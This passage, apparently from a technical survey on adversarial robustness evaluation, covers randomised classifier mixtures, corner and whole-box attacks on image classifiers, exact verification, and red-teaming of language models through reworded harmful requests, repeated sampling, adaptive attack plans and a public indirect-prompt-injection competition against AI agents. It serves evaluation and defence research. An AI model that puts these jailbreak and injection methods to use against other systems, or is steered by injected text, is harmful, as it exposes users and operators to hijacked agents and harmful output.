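Mixing therefore helps when the two classifiers are about equally robust but have different weaknesses. In the example on the line, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1/2 and the individual risks are equal, so the even mixture is better. The condition also explains why the earlier mixtures failed, since they combined one fairly robust classifier with one that had no robustness. An attack on one network tends to work on others, so real classifiers often share weaknesses, which keeps $p_1$ small.

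Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if $M$ classifiers are ordered by increasing risk, and $\eta_k$ is the risk of the $k$th, then no mixture of them can have a risk below the smallest of the ratios $\eta_k/k$. Four classifiers that each fail on 51% of images under attack could therefore, in principle, form a mixture that fails on about 13%.

Their experiments did not come close to that limit, but they found gains under ARC. They trained each new classifier against attacks on the whole mixture so far. A mixture of four ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached 52.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 48.7% for one network. A mixture of networks that they had adversarially trained separately, from different random starts, did nearly as well, at 51.4%.

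In the same year, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, proposed an algorithm that updates both the classifiers and their probabilities. They proved that an idealised continuous-time version converges to an equilibrium. They also retested the earlier methods under two gradient attacks, counting an image as safe only to the extent that the mixture withstood both. The method of Pinot and colleagues had 53.3% accuracy under the attack that used the ordinary training loss, but 45.0% under the two attacks combined. Xie, Zhang and colleagues' method did better than a single network, but they did not test it with ARC, so its gain may be smaller than it looks.

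The table collects the CIFAR-10 results. The base networks differ, so only the comparison within each row is fair.

| Mixture | Tested by | Attack | Single network | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinot's method, 2 models | Pinot and colleagues | PGD on the average loss | 42% | 55% |
| Pinot's method, 2 models | Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) | ARC (PGD for the single network) | 45.7% | 40.7% |
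| Pinot's method, 2 models | Xie and colleagues | Two gradient attacks | 47.6% | 45.0% |
| Meunier's method, 4 models | Xie and colleagues | Two gradient attacks | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| Xie's method, 4 models | Xie and colleagues | Two gradient attacks | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| Dbouk and Shanbhag's method, 4 models | Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) | ARC | 48.7% | 52.1% |

### Do randomised defences help?

Supporters of randomised defences can cite the proof that mixtures are sometimes strictly better and the 3.4-point gain that remained under ARC. A mixture is also never less robust than its least robust member, because its risk is convex in the probabilities $\alpha$. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that the same guarantee does not hold for an ordinary ensemble, which averages its members' scores and gives one deterministic answer.

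Much of the gain may come from having several networks, whether or not the defender picks among them at random. In the 2023 experiments, an ordinary ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks also reached about 52.1%. The mixture's main advantage was that it needed less computation, since it ran one network per image instead of four. The defence also depends on the attacker not seeing which network is drawn, and an attacker who can try again gets a new draw each time.

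A developer can sometimes remove the randomness afterwards. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. The developer fixes many noise samples in advance and takes a majority vote over the answers. This works if the randomised classifier is usually right on attacked inputs. It would not help in the example on the line, where the two classifiers disagree about each attacked negative example.

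Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) still list classifier randomisation among their topics in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. On the evidence so far, a well-trained mixture probably offers a small gain in robustness and takes little compute to run. An evaluator should not accept a claim of a larger gain unless it has been tested with an attack designed for mixtures.

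### Finished models and fixed test suites

An evaluator who measures a finished model moves last, so searching over single attacks is enough to find the worst-case expected loss, even if the model randomises. The same is true of an evaluator who keeps the tests secret until training is over.

An evaluator who publishes a test suite moves first. In the chatbot example, a suite made only of role-play prompts leads the developer to choose the role-play patch and report a failure rate of 5%. A suite with equal numbers of both attacks gives 22.5% under either patch. The suite doesn't need to be random, since a fixed list split evenly has the same average failure rate as choosing the attack for each prompt by coin toss.

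The result depends on the proportions in which the attacks are mixed. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes a general attacker that picks its method at random according to preset weights, for use in training or evaluation. If an evaluator gave role-play a weight of 90% and the cipher 10%, the developer would again choose the role-play patch and report 8.5%, little more than with role-play alone.

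The best weights depend on how developers can respond, which evaluators rarely know, but evaluators can approximate the weights by simulating the game. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the average of the other side's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach optimal play in any finite game of this kind. At each step, the evaluator searches for the best single attack against a known mixture of models, so it still needs to consider only deterministic attacks. Pinot and colleagues thought the method required too much computation for image classifiers, because the defender also has to train a new model at every step.

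Even the best fixed suite can understate the risk of the model that a developer releases. In the chatbot example, the balanced suite gives 22.5%, but once the developer has chosen a patch, an attacker can switch to the other attack and succeed in 40% of attempts. The minimax theorem allows this gap because it equates the suite's value with the worst case of the best *mixture* of patches, and the developer has released only one. New kinds of attack widen the gap. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that a classifier trained against known attacks may fail against one that its developers did not use in training. To measure the released model's worst-case risk, an evaluator therefore has to attack it again after training.

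## Experiments on image classifiers: searching the corners of a perturbation set

An evaluator who attacks a finished image classifier can ignore randomised attacks, but still has to find the worst change to each image. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, searching only the corners of the box of allowed changes would save a lot of work. Bauer's principle does not justify this shortcut for most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the pixel values. Evaluators therefore need experiments to measure how much a corner search misses.

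### Linear classifiers and the sign method

Suppose a classifier gives an image $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$ and predicts the label 1 or −1 from the score's sign. If the correct label is $y$, the margin is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is convex in $m$. Since $m$ is affine in the change $\delta$ to the image, the loss is also convex in $\delta$, so some corner of the box of allowed changes maximises it.

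We can find that corner directly. The loss rises as the margin falls, and

$$y\,w\cdot\delta=\sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i\;\ge\;-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,$$

with equality when $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ for every $i$. With weights $(2,-1)$, label 1 and a limit of 0.1, the worst change is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, which cuts the margin by $0.2+0.1=0.3$. The next worst corner, $(-0.1,-0.1)$, cuts it by only 0.1, and the other two raise it.

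Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which applies the same idea to any classifier with a gradient:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell\big).$$

For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst corner. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a data set of 28 by 28 greyscale digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Many small changes add up: if the $n$ weights have average size $a$, the margin falls by $\varepsilon an$, although no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. (Their formula for the worst-case loss has a sign error when $y=-1$. The correct loss is $\log(1+e^{\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|-m})$.)

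For a neural network, the method treats the loss as if it were linear around the original image. It still made one of its inventors' networks misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal, and that repeating it in smaller steps works better. PGD, the attack described in the previous section, does this.

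The error in the linear approximation depends on curvature. Suppose the gradient is $g$ at the original image and changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. For $n$ pixel values, the loss anywhere in the box differs from its linear approximation by at most $\lambda n\varepsilon^2/2$. The sign corner has the largest linear gain, $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, so the loss anywhere in the box exceeds the loss at the sign corner by at most $\lambda n\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, this bound is much smaller than the linear gain.

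*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for an attacker who can give one pixel any colour. Compared with a random corner of the colour range, the corner chosen by the gradient lowers the margin further, on average, by at least

$$\tfrac12\sum_{c=1}^{C}|g_c|-\lambda C,$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels. If the curvature is large, this bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

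### A maximum inside the box

Many networks use the activation function $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$, whose gradient jumps at 0, so no finite $\lambda$ works there. Three such units are enough to hide a failure from a corner search. Let

$$T(d)=\mathrm{relu}(d+1)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(d)+\mathrm{relu}(d-1)$$

be the loss when the attacker changes one pixel by $d$, with $d$ between −1 and 1. It rises in a straight line from 0 at $d=-1$ to 1 at $d=0$, then falls back to 0 at $d=1$. If the classifier fails whenever the loss exceeds 1/2, a search of the two corners reports no failure.

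The peak in this example is at the original image, so an evaluator who also tested that image would notice the problem. Replacing $d$ with $2d-1$ moves the peak to $d=1/2$. The classifier is then right on the original image and at both corners, but fails for every $d$ between 1/4 and 3/4.

With many pixels, corners can often have much the same effect as points inside the box. If $d$ is the average change over 100 pixels, an attacker can produce $d=1/2$ by changing 75 pixels by 1 and the other 25 by −1. More generally, suppose the first layer of a network computes $k$ weighted sums of the pixel values, and everything after it depends only on those sums. For any worst change, the changes in the box that give the same $k$ sums form a compact convex set on which the loss is constant, so each extreme point of that set is also a worst change. By the counting argument behind Winkler's theorem, an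 extreme point has at most $k$ pixels strictly between their limits. If it had more, the attacker could move those pixels in either of two opposite directions without changing any of the sums, so the point would not be extreme.

For a network with 200 units in its first layer and 784 input pixels, at least one worst-case change therefore has at least 584 pixels at their limits. This may help explain why corner searches work, but it does not guarantee that they do, because the remaining 200 pixels can matter. The argument also gives no bound for most convolutional networks, because their first layers compute more sums than the image has pixel values.

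### Searching $2^{3072}$ corners

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its box has $2^{3072}$ corners, or about $10^{925}$. Maximising even a convex function over a cube can be hard, so an attack needs a good heuristic for choosing which corners to try.

Random corners make weak attacks. For a linear classifier with $n$ weights of equal size $a$, the worst corner cuts the margin by $\varepsilon an$. At a random corner most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically moves by only about $\varepsilon a\sqrt n$. For an image with $n = 3{,}072$ values, the worst corner is therefore about 55 times as strong as a typical random one. This also makes random corners less useful for training. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on them still misclassified 86.2% of images under the sign attack, compared with 17.9% for one trained on the sign attack.

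*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) restricts the search to corners to avoid needing gradients. Its black-box attack uses only the model's output scores, while a white-box attack such as PGD also uses the model's gradients. The attack divides the image into blocks and switches a block between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ whenever this raises the loss. It then splits each block into quarters and repeats. On 32 by 32 images, it starts with 192 blocks, counting each colour separately, instead of 3,072 individual values.

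*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler method. It starts with random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a random square, pushes each colour in it to one of the two limits, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. On an ImageNet classifier it needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs instead of squares.

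### Corner searches against searches of the whole box

The table gives the share of images each model misclassified under attack. The two MNIST rows include images the model got wrong without any attack.

| Data, limit and model | Corner search | Search of the whole box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, adversarially trained | 48.0% (Moon and colleagues) | 47.2% (PGD) |
| ImageNet, 0.05, ordinary training | 98.5% (Moon and colleagues) | 99.9% (PGD) |
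| ImageNet, 0.01, ordinary training | 81.3% (Moon and colleagues) | 99.5% (PGD) |
| MNIST, 0.3, adversarially trained | 11.75% (Square Attack) | 11.87% (best white-box attack) |
| MNIST, 0.3, trained with the TRADES method | 7.42% (Square Attack) | 6.67% (best white-box attack) |

On CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues' corner search did slightly better than PGD. It used 1,261 queries on average, while PGD took only 20 steps, so a longer PGD run might have beaten it. The TRADES result is stronger evidence for corner searches, because other researchers had already tried to break that model without a limit on computation.

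The large gap on ImageNet at a limit of 0.01 is more likely due to a shortage of queries than to many failures lying away from the corners, since Moon and colleagues allowed only 10,000 queries per image. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the query budget can matter. Its attack tries all eight combinations of $\pm\varepsilon$ for the three colours of one pixel, keeps the best if it lowers the margin, and moves to the next pixel. On an ImageNet classifier with a limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 60.0% of images with 20,000 queries and on 99.9% with 400,000.

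GreedyPixel leaves a pixel unchanged if none of the eight combinations helps, so each colour value changes by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$, and the method is not strictly a corner search. With access to gradients, it succeeded on 16.5%, 14.0% and 21.4% of images against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, reached 16.0%, 13.1% and 20.7%. AutoAttack did slightly better than both, at 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8%, but it combines several attacks, including Square Attack, so it is not a pure test of searching the whole box.

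After one pass over the image, changing a single pixel can still improve the attack, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say, because a later change can make an earlier choice worth revising. A full pass that changes nothing would guarantee that no single-pixel change helps, but a better corner could still exist several changes away, as in the ring example.

The choice of corner search can matter far more than the restriction to corners. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST model trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that makes gradients uninformative. SignHunter, another corner search, left the model's accuracy at 62.1%, while Square Attack cut it to 6.1%. A single run of PGD over the whole box left it at 62.4%, and PGD needed 10,000 random restarts to reach 4.1%.

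Several groups have also looked at where successful attacks end up. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most pixels had changed by the full amount allowed. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 successful AutoAttack examples with a limit of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the values had changed by the full amount, but on ImageNet only 42.23% had. These results are poor evidence about where the loss is highest. PGD moves every value by the same step size in the direction of the gradient's sign, which pushes it toward corners whatever the shape of the loss. An attack may also stop inside the box because it has already succeeded.

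A corner search that finds a misclassified image proves that the model fails on that image, and the table suggests that searching corners is often enough to find such failures. But a corner search cannot prove that the remaining images are safe. If a corner search and PGD both find nothing, the model may still fail on an image that neither method tested.

### Failures between the corners

Some real networks behave like the function $T$. Developers sometimes train a network on sign-method attacks because this is much faster than training on PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0% on the training data. One suggested cause is that the sign method, without a random starting point, changes every pixel value by 0 or by the full limit, so the training examples include no changes in between. Starting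 from a random point in the box makes the failure less likely.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reproduced this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training data, accuracy rose sharply under the sign attack but fell sharply under PGD. A new decision boundary appeared along the direction of the attack, and small steps in that direction caused misclassification more often than full-sized ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports the same distortion. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that training with large steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the box and let it rise inside. In its experiments, images with large gradients were more likely to cause the problem.

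These results show that an evaluator should not rely on the one corner that the sign method picks. They are weaker evidence against searching many corners, because a network that resists the sign corner may fail at others. The evaluator can cheaply check for this kind of failure by testing fractions of the full step. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe a training method that looks for the smallest fraction that works,

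$$k^*=\min\{k\in[0,1]:f(x+k\delta)\ne y\},$$

where $\delta$ is the full sign step and $f(x+k\delta)$ is the predicted label. Trying ten values of $k$ takes only ten queries per image.

### Exact verification

For small networks, an evaluator can search the whole box without missing anything. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the network as a set of linear constraints plus some variables that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the input $z$ of a relu unit lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Its output $h$ then satisfies

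$$h\ge0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le ua,\quad h\le z-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

These constraints force $h=0$ if $a=0$ and $h=z$ if $a=1$. Once every $a$ is fixed, the network is affine on the part of the box where that pattern of values holds. The solver uses bounds to rule out most patterns and solves linear programs for the rest.

Bauer's principle applies to each of these parts because each is a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides, and the difference between a wrong label's score and the correct label's score is affine on it. So the difference is largest at a corner of the polytope, and that corner may be well inside the original box. For $T$, the parts are the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, and the maximum is at 0, the corner they share.

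Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact results with PGD on a small convolutional network for MNIST, using a separately trained version for each limit:

| Limit | Errors found by PGD | Exact error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At a limit of 0.4, PGD missed a fifth of the images on which the network could fail, even though it could search the whole box. It was much more likely to miss a failure if the smallest change that fools the network was close to the limit. This fits with *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), which found that a strong attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the smallest possible distance. An attack that close can still miss a failure if the limit lies between the smallest possible distance and the distance the attack reached.

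Tjeng and colleagues do not report how many of the failures could also occur at corners. An evaluator could find out by running the solver twice, the second time requiring every pixel to take one of its two extreme values. The difference between the two error rates would be the share of test images on which a perfect corner search misses a failure of that network. This would be a much better test than comparing two attacks, because both attacks may miss failures.

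Exact verification does not yet scale to large models. Tjeng and colleagues handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units, but it had been trained with a method that makes verification easier, and the solver still ran out of time on 0.31% of images. *Fast is better than free* verified small adversarially trained MNIST networks at a perturbation limit of 0.1, but at 0.3 the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. Researchers are still trying to speed up verification. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for formulations that are easier to solve, and one of its test problems is to find the smallest total change that makes a network give a chosen wrong label.

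### Euclidean balls and sparse changes

The extreme points are the corners here because the allowed changes form a box. If the attacker is instead limited in the Euclidean length of the change, the allowed changes form a ball. Every point on the ball's boundary is extreme, so even for a convex loss, Bauer's principle only narrows the search to the whole sphere.

A linear classifier is still easy to attack. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the worst change for logistic regression under any norm. For the Euclidean norm it is

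$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2},$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the length of $w$. With weights $(2,-1)$ and a limit of 0.1, this cuts the margin by $0.1\sqrt5$, or about 0.224. The best corner of the largest square that fits in the disc cuts it by 0.212, which is nearly as much. But the difference can be large in high dimensions. If the classifier uses only one of 784 pixels, the ball lets the attacker spend the whole limit on that pixel, while a corner of the inscribed box changes it by only $\varepsilon/28$.

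Andriushchenko and colleagues compared two attacks with a Euclidean limit of 2.5 on an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The Euclidean version of SignHunter searches only the corners of the box inscribed in the Euclidean ball, so it can change each pixel by only about 0.09. It left the network with 94.9% accuracy. The Euclidean version of Square Attack, which can concentrate its changes in a few places, reduced accuracy to 2.4%.

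Another common rule lets the attacker change at most $t$ pixels, but by any amount. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) explains that the allowed images then form a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of $t$ pixels. The union is not convex, but each piece is a box, so a convex loss is highest at a corner of one of them. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and $t=1$, an evaluator can test all $1{,}024\times8=8{,}192$ corners. For $t=2$ there are about 34 million.

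## Evidence from language models: worst prompts and repeated attempts

Prompts are discrete, so an evaluator attacking a chatbot must compare individual prompts rather than search a box of allowed changes. If the adversary gets one attempt and the risk is expected harm, some single prompt on the list is at least as harmful as any mixture, by the same argument as in the three-attack example. In recent measurements, the gap between the worst prompt and the average one ranges from a few percentage points to several orders of magnitude.

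### Worst wordings and average wordings

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had the language model Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated how likely several other models were to give a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from about one in eight million to 28%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%.

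Nobody can measure one in a million by counting failures in a few thousand answers. Angell and colleagues instead altered each model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often. They sampled answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the unsafe version and corrected for the change by computing

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an answer under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their direct checks used 10,000 samples per request, so the very smallest figures are uncertain. The high figures are more reliable, because direct sampling from the worst rewordings agreed with the estimates.

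*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 370 harmful requests on five models, each in its original wording and four others with the same meaning. No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. For three of the models, the table gives the share of requests that produced an unsafe answer under three kinds of adversary.

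| Adversary's choice | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random wording for each request | 8.8% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| The worst single wording for all requests | 13.5% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| The worst wording for each request | 16.8% | 25.1% | 27.8% |

The adversary in the last row is still deterministic because it uses a fixed rule to choose a wording for each request, like the attacker who replaces each image with one altered image. An evaluator who used only the single wording that works best across all requests would miss almost half of the unsafe answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

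Public competitions show a similar gap for AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through text in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models. The success rates rose about fivefold for those two models, to 2.5% and 45%, and reached 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Even these rates are averages over many attacks. The 44 selected attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

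The worst wording of a prompt is hard to identify without running it. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that neither a model's preferences nor the probability it assigns to a prompt reliably identifies the worst paraphrase. The worst paraphrases tended to lie farther from the original query in the model's internal representation, which gives an evaluator some guidance on where to sample.

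### Trying again with fresh randomness

Adversaries can usually try more than once. Suppose an adversary draws a new prompt from $Q$ for each of $k$ attempts, and the model's randomness is also fresh each time. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-\big(1-R(Q)\big)^k,$$

where $R(Q)$ is the average success rate. This expression rises with $R(Q)$, so the adversary can simply repeat the strongest prompt, as in the three-attack example. The risk is concave in $Q$, but it is also quasiconvex, like the entropic risk measure.

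Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each and comparing the results with a single answer in which the model always picked its most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | After 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
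| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge, the model that labels each answer, may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would still have at least one flagged after 10,000 tries. The last column is therefore reliable only if false alarms are very rare, and people should check a sample of the rare flagged answers behind it.

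Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied judges whose verdicts are themselves randomised. When they counted an attack as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful", success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The number of verdicts made no difference when the judge's randomness was switched off. But the stricter rule is not necessarily more accurate, because a judge that correctly labels a harmful answer 95% of the time would return ten "harmful" verdicts in a row only about 60% of the time. Using the average of the verdicts, or a deterministic judge, avoids this problem.

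Repetition can also change which attack method looks strongest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate after 15 attempts. This is consistent with the formula above, which applies to one request at a time. Suppose method 1 always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while method 2 works 20% of the time on every request. Method 1 stays at 30% however often the adversary tries, while method 2 reaches 36% after two attempts. An adversary who knew the success rates for each request would choose a method separately for each one, and repeating that method would again be enough.

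Feng and colleagues assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The share of requests that the attacker has not yet broken after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly like $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If $\alpha=0.4$ and the attacker has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is

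$$1-0.40\times\Big(\frac{100}{1000}\Big)^{0.4}\approx 84\%.$$

With 100 samples per request, forecasts of this kind were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

### When something hidden persists

Repeating the best prompt can fail if the attempts share something the adversary does not know. Suppose a company runs two versions of a chatbot and assigns each user to one with equal probability. Prompt $a$ always beats version 1 and never version 2, while prompt $b$ does the opposite. The adversary has two attempts, both against the same version.

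Repeating either prompt succeeds with probability 50%. If the adversary draws a prompt independently for each attempt, using $a$ with probability $w$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-(1-w)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-w^2\big]=\tfrac12+w(1-w).$$

This is 75% at $w=1/2$, so the even mixture beats both single prompts. Each bracket either only rises or only falls as $w$ increases, so it is quasiconvex, but the sum of the brackets is not. A sum of two ratios can fail to be quasiconvex in the same way.

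The fixed plan "$a$, then $b$" succeeds every time, so the adversary did not need randomness. The evaluator mistakenly treated single prompts as the adversary's only deterministic choices. Two attempts allow four fixed plans, $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$, which succeed with probabilities 50%, 100%, 100% and 50%, respectively. Drawing each prompt independently with equal probability produces each plan a quarter of the time, so its average success rate is 75%.

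Bauer's principle applies to the set of all distributions over these four plans, where the success rate is affine, but not to the smaller set of independent draws, because that set is not convex. For example, tossing one coin to choose between $aa$ and $bb$ mixes two members of the smaller set, but the result is not an independent draw because the second prompt always matches the first.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to this example. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 and sent the original wording of all 370 requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Repetition drew no unsafe answers to requests that the model had answered safely the first time, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in their wording. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer stayed at 7.6% after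 five repetitions but rose to 16.8% with five different wordings. Here, the model's reaction to each wording persists between attempts. An adversary who already knows that reaction needs only one attempt, but one who does not should vary the wording.

Whether to repeat a prompt or vary it therefore depends on the source of the failures. Angell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and uncovered many harmful answers by repetition alone. An evaluator can find out which case applies by using part of the query budget to repeat one prompt and part to try new wordings.

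### Whole plans, including adaptive ones

A realistic adversary also reacts to the model's answers. Suppose the model has three equally likely versions, each vulnerable to a different prompt, and the adversary gets two attempts. A fixed list of two of these prompts succeeds with probability 2/3. If the reply to a failed first attempt reveals the version, the adversary can send the right prompt next and always succeed. This adaptive plan is also deterministic, because a fixed rule selects each prompt based on the conversation so far.

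The general argument conditions on the adversary's coin tosses. Let the adversary make all of its random choices before the first attempt and write them down as $\omega$. Once $\omega$ is fixed, the adversary follows a deterministic plan $\pi_\omega$. Let $S(\pi)$ be the success probability of plan $\pi$, averaged over the model's own randomness and anything hidden. If the adversary's coin tosses are independent of both, its overall success probability is

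$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[S(\pi_\omega)\big]\le\sup_\pi S(\pi).$$

If there are finitely many prompts, possible replies and attempts, there are finitely many plans, and one of them attains the supremum. The same argument works for any expected loss over the whole conversation. It does not work for CVaR, which can be higher for a mixture of plans than for any single plan, because the same threshold applies to every plan in the mixture.

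An adversary can randomise at each step or draw a whole plan at random at the start. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that these two methods can produce the same probability of every outcome in a finite game with perfect recall, meaning that the player remembers their own earlier moves and everything they have observed. Drawing the plan in advance therefore does not restrict the adversary in such a game.

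Randomizing can partly make up for an attacker's lack of memory. Suppose an automated attacker writes each prompt in a new session and cannot tell whether it is on its first or second attempt. In the two-version example, its only deterministic options are to send $a$ both times or $b$ both times, and either one succeeds half the time. Tossing a coin in each session succeeds 75% of the time. A counter that records the attempt number would raise the attacker's success rate to 100% by letting it send $a$ first and $b$ second.

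The number of plans grows very quickly. With 10 prompts, three attempts and a model whose replies are either "refused" or "answered", there are 1,000 fixed lists but $10^{1+2+4}$, or 10 million, adaptive plans. An evaluator will often have to search them with a randomised program. If the program has no other source of randomness, fixing its random seed makes each run a deterministic plan, and some seed does at least as well as the average over seeds. Recording the seeds lets the evaluator rerun the strongest plan.

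### Why automated attackers need variety

Developers of automated attackers work hard to keep the attacks diverse, and this diversity can be useful even when one prompt or plan is enough in the worst case. It can improve coverage when the evaluator does not yet know which attack is worst. It can also help against hidden variation, like the two versions, and against a model that learns from the attacks.

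*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states coverage as its aim. Its method first generates many different goals for the attacker, then uses reinforcement learning to reward attacks that achieve the goal and differ from earlier attempts. The reward for novelty helps the search reach prompts it would otherwise miss. Coverage has much in common with hidden variation, because the evaluator does not know the model's weak points until the search ends, and those weak points stay the same from one attempt to the next.

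*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B a more effective attacker, but its successful attacks were slightly less diverse on average than those of the untrained model. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals, but in other runs training collapsed and produced very poor attackers. An evaluator who only needs coverage may be safer combining the attacks of several attackers than training one to be both effective and diverse.

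In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender, so that the defence improved as the attacks did. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few types of attack, as we would expect if one attack is enough against a fixed model. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse, measured by semantic similarity.

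They also prove that a defender at equilibrium gives every prompt a safe response, meaning one that a reward model scores at 0 or higher. The game is zero-sum, and the proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its expected score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could lower the expected score below 0 by sending that prompt every time, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider attackers who switch to a single prompt. It does not show that training reaches an equilibrium or that the reward model recognises every harmful answer.

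*MAGIC* (2026) sets up a similar game but requires the defender to give its best response to each prompt separately, after seeing it. If a developer could really train such a defender, an attacker who commits to a distribution $Q$ would gain nothing by mixing. The defender's lowest achievable expected loss would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\min_z \ell(y,z)\Big],$$

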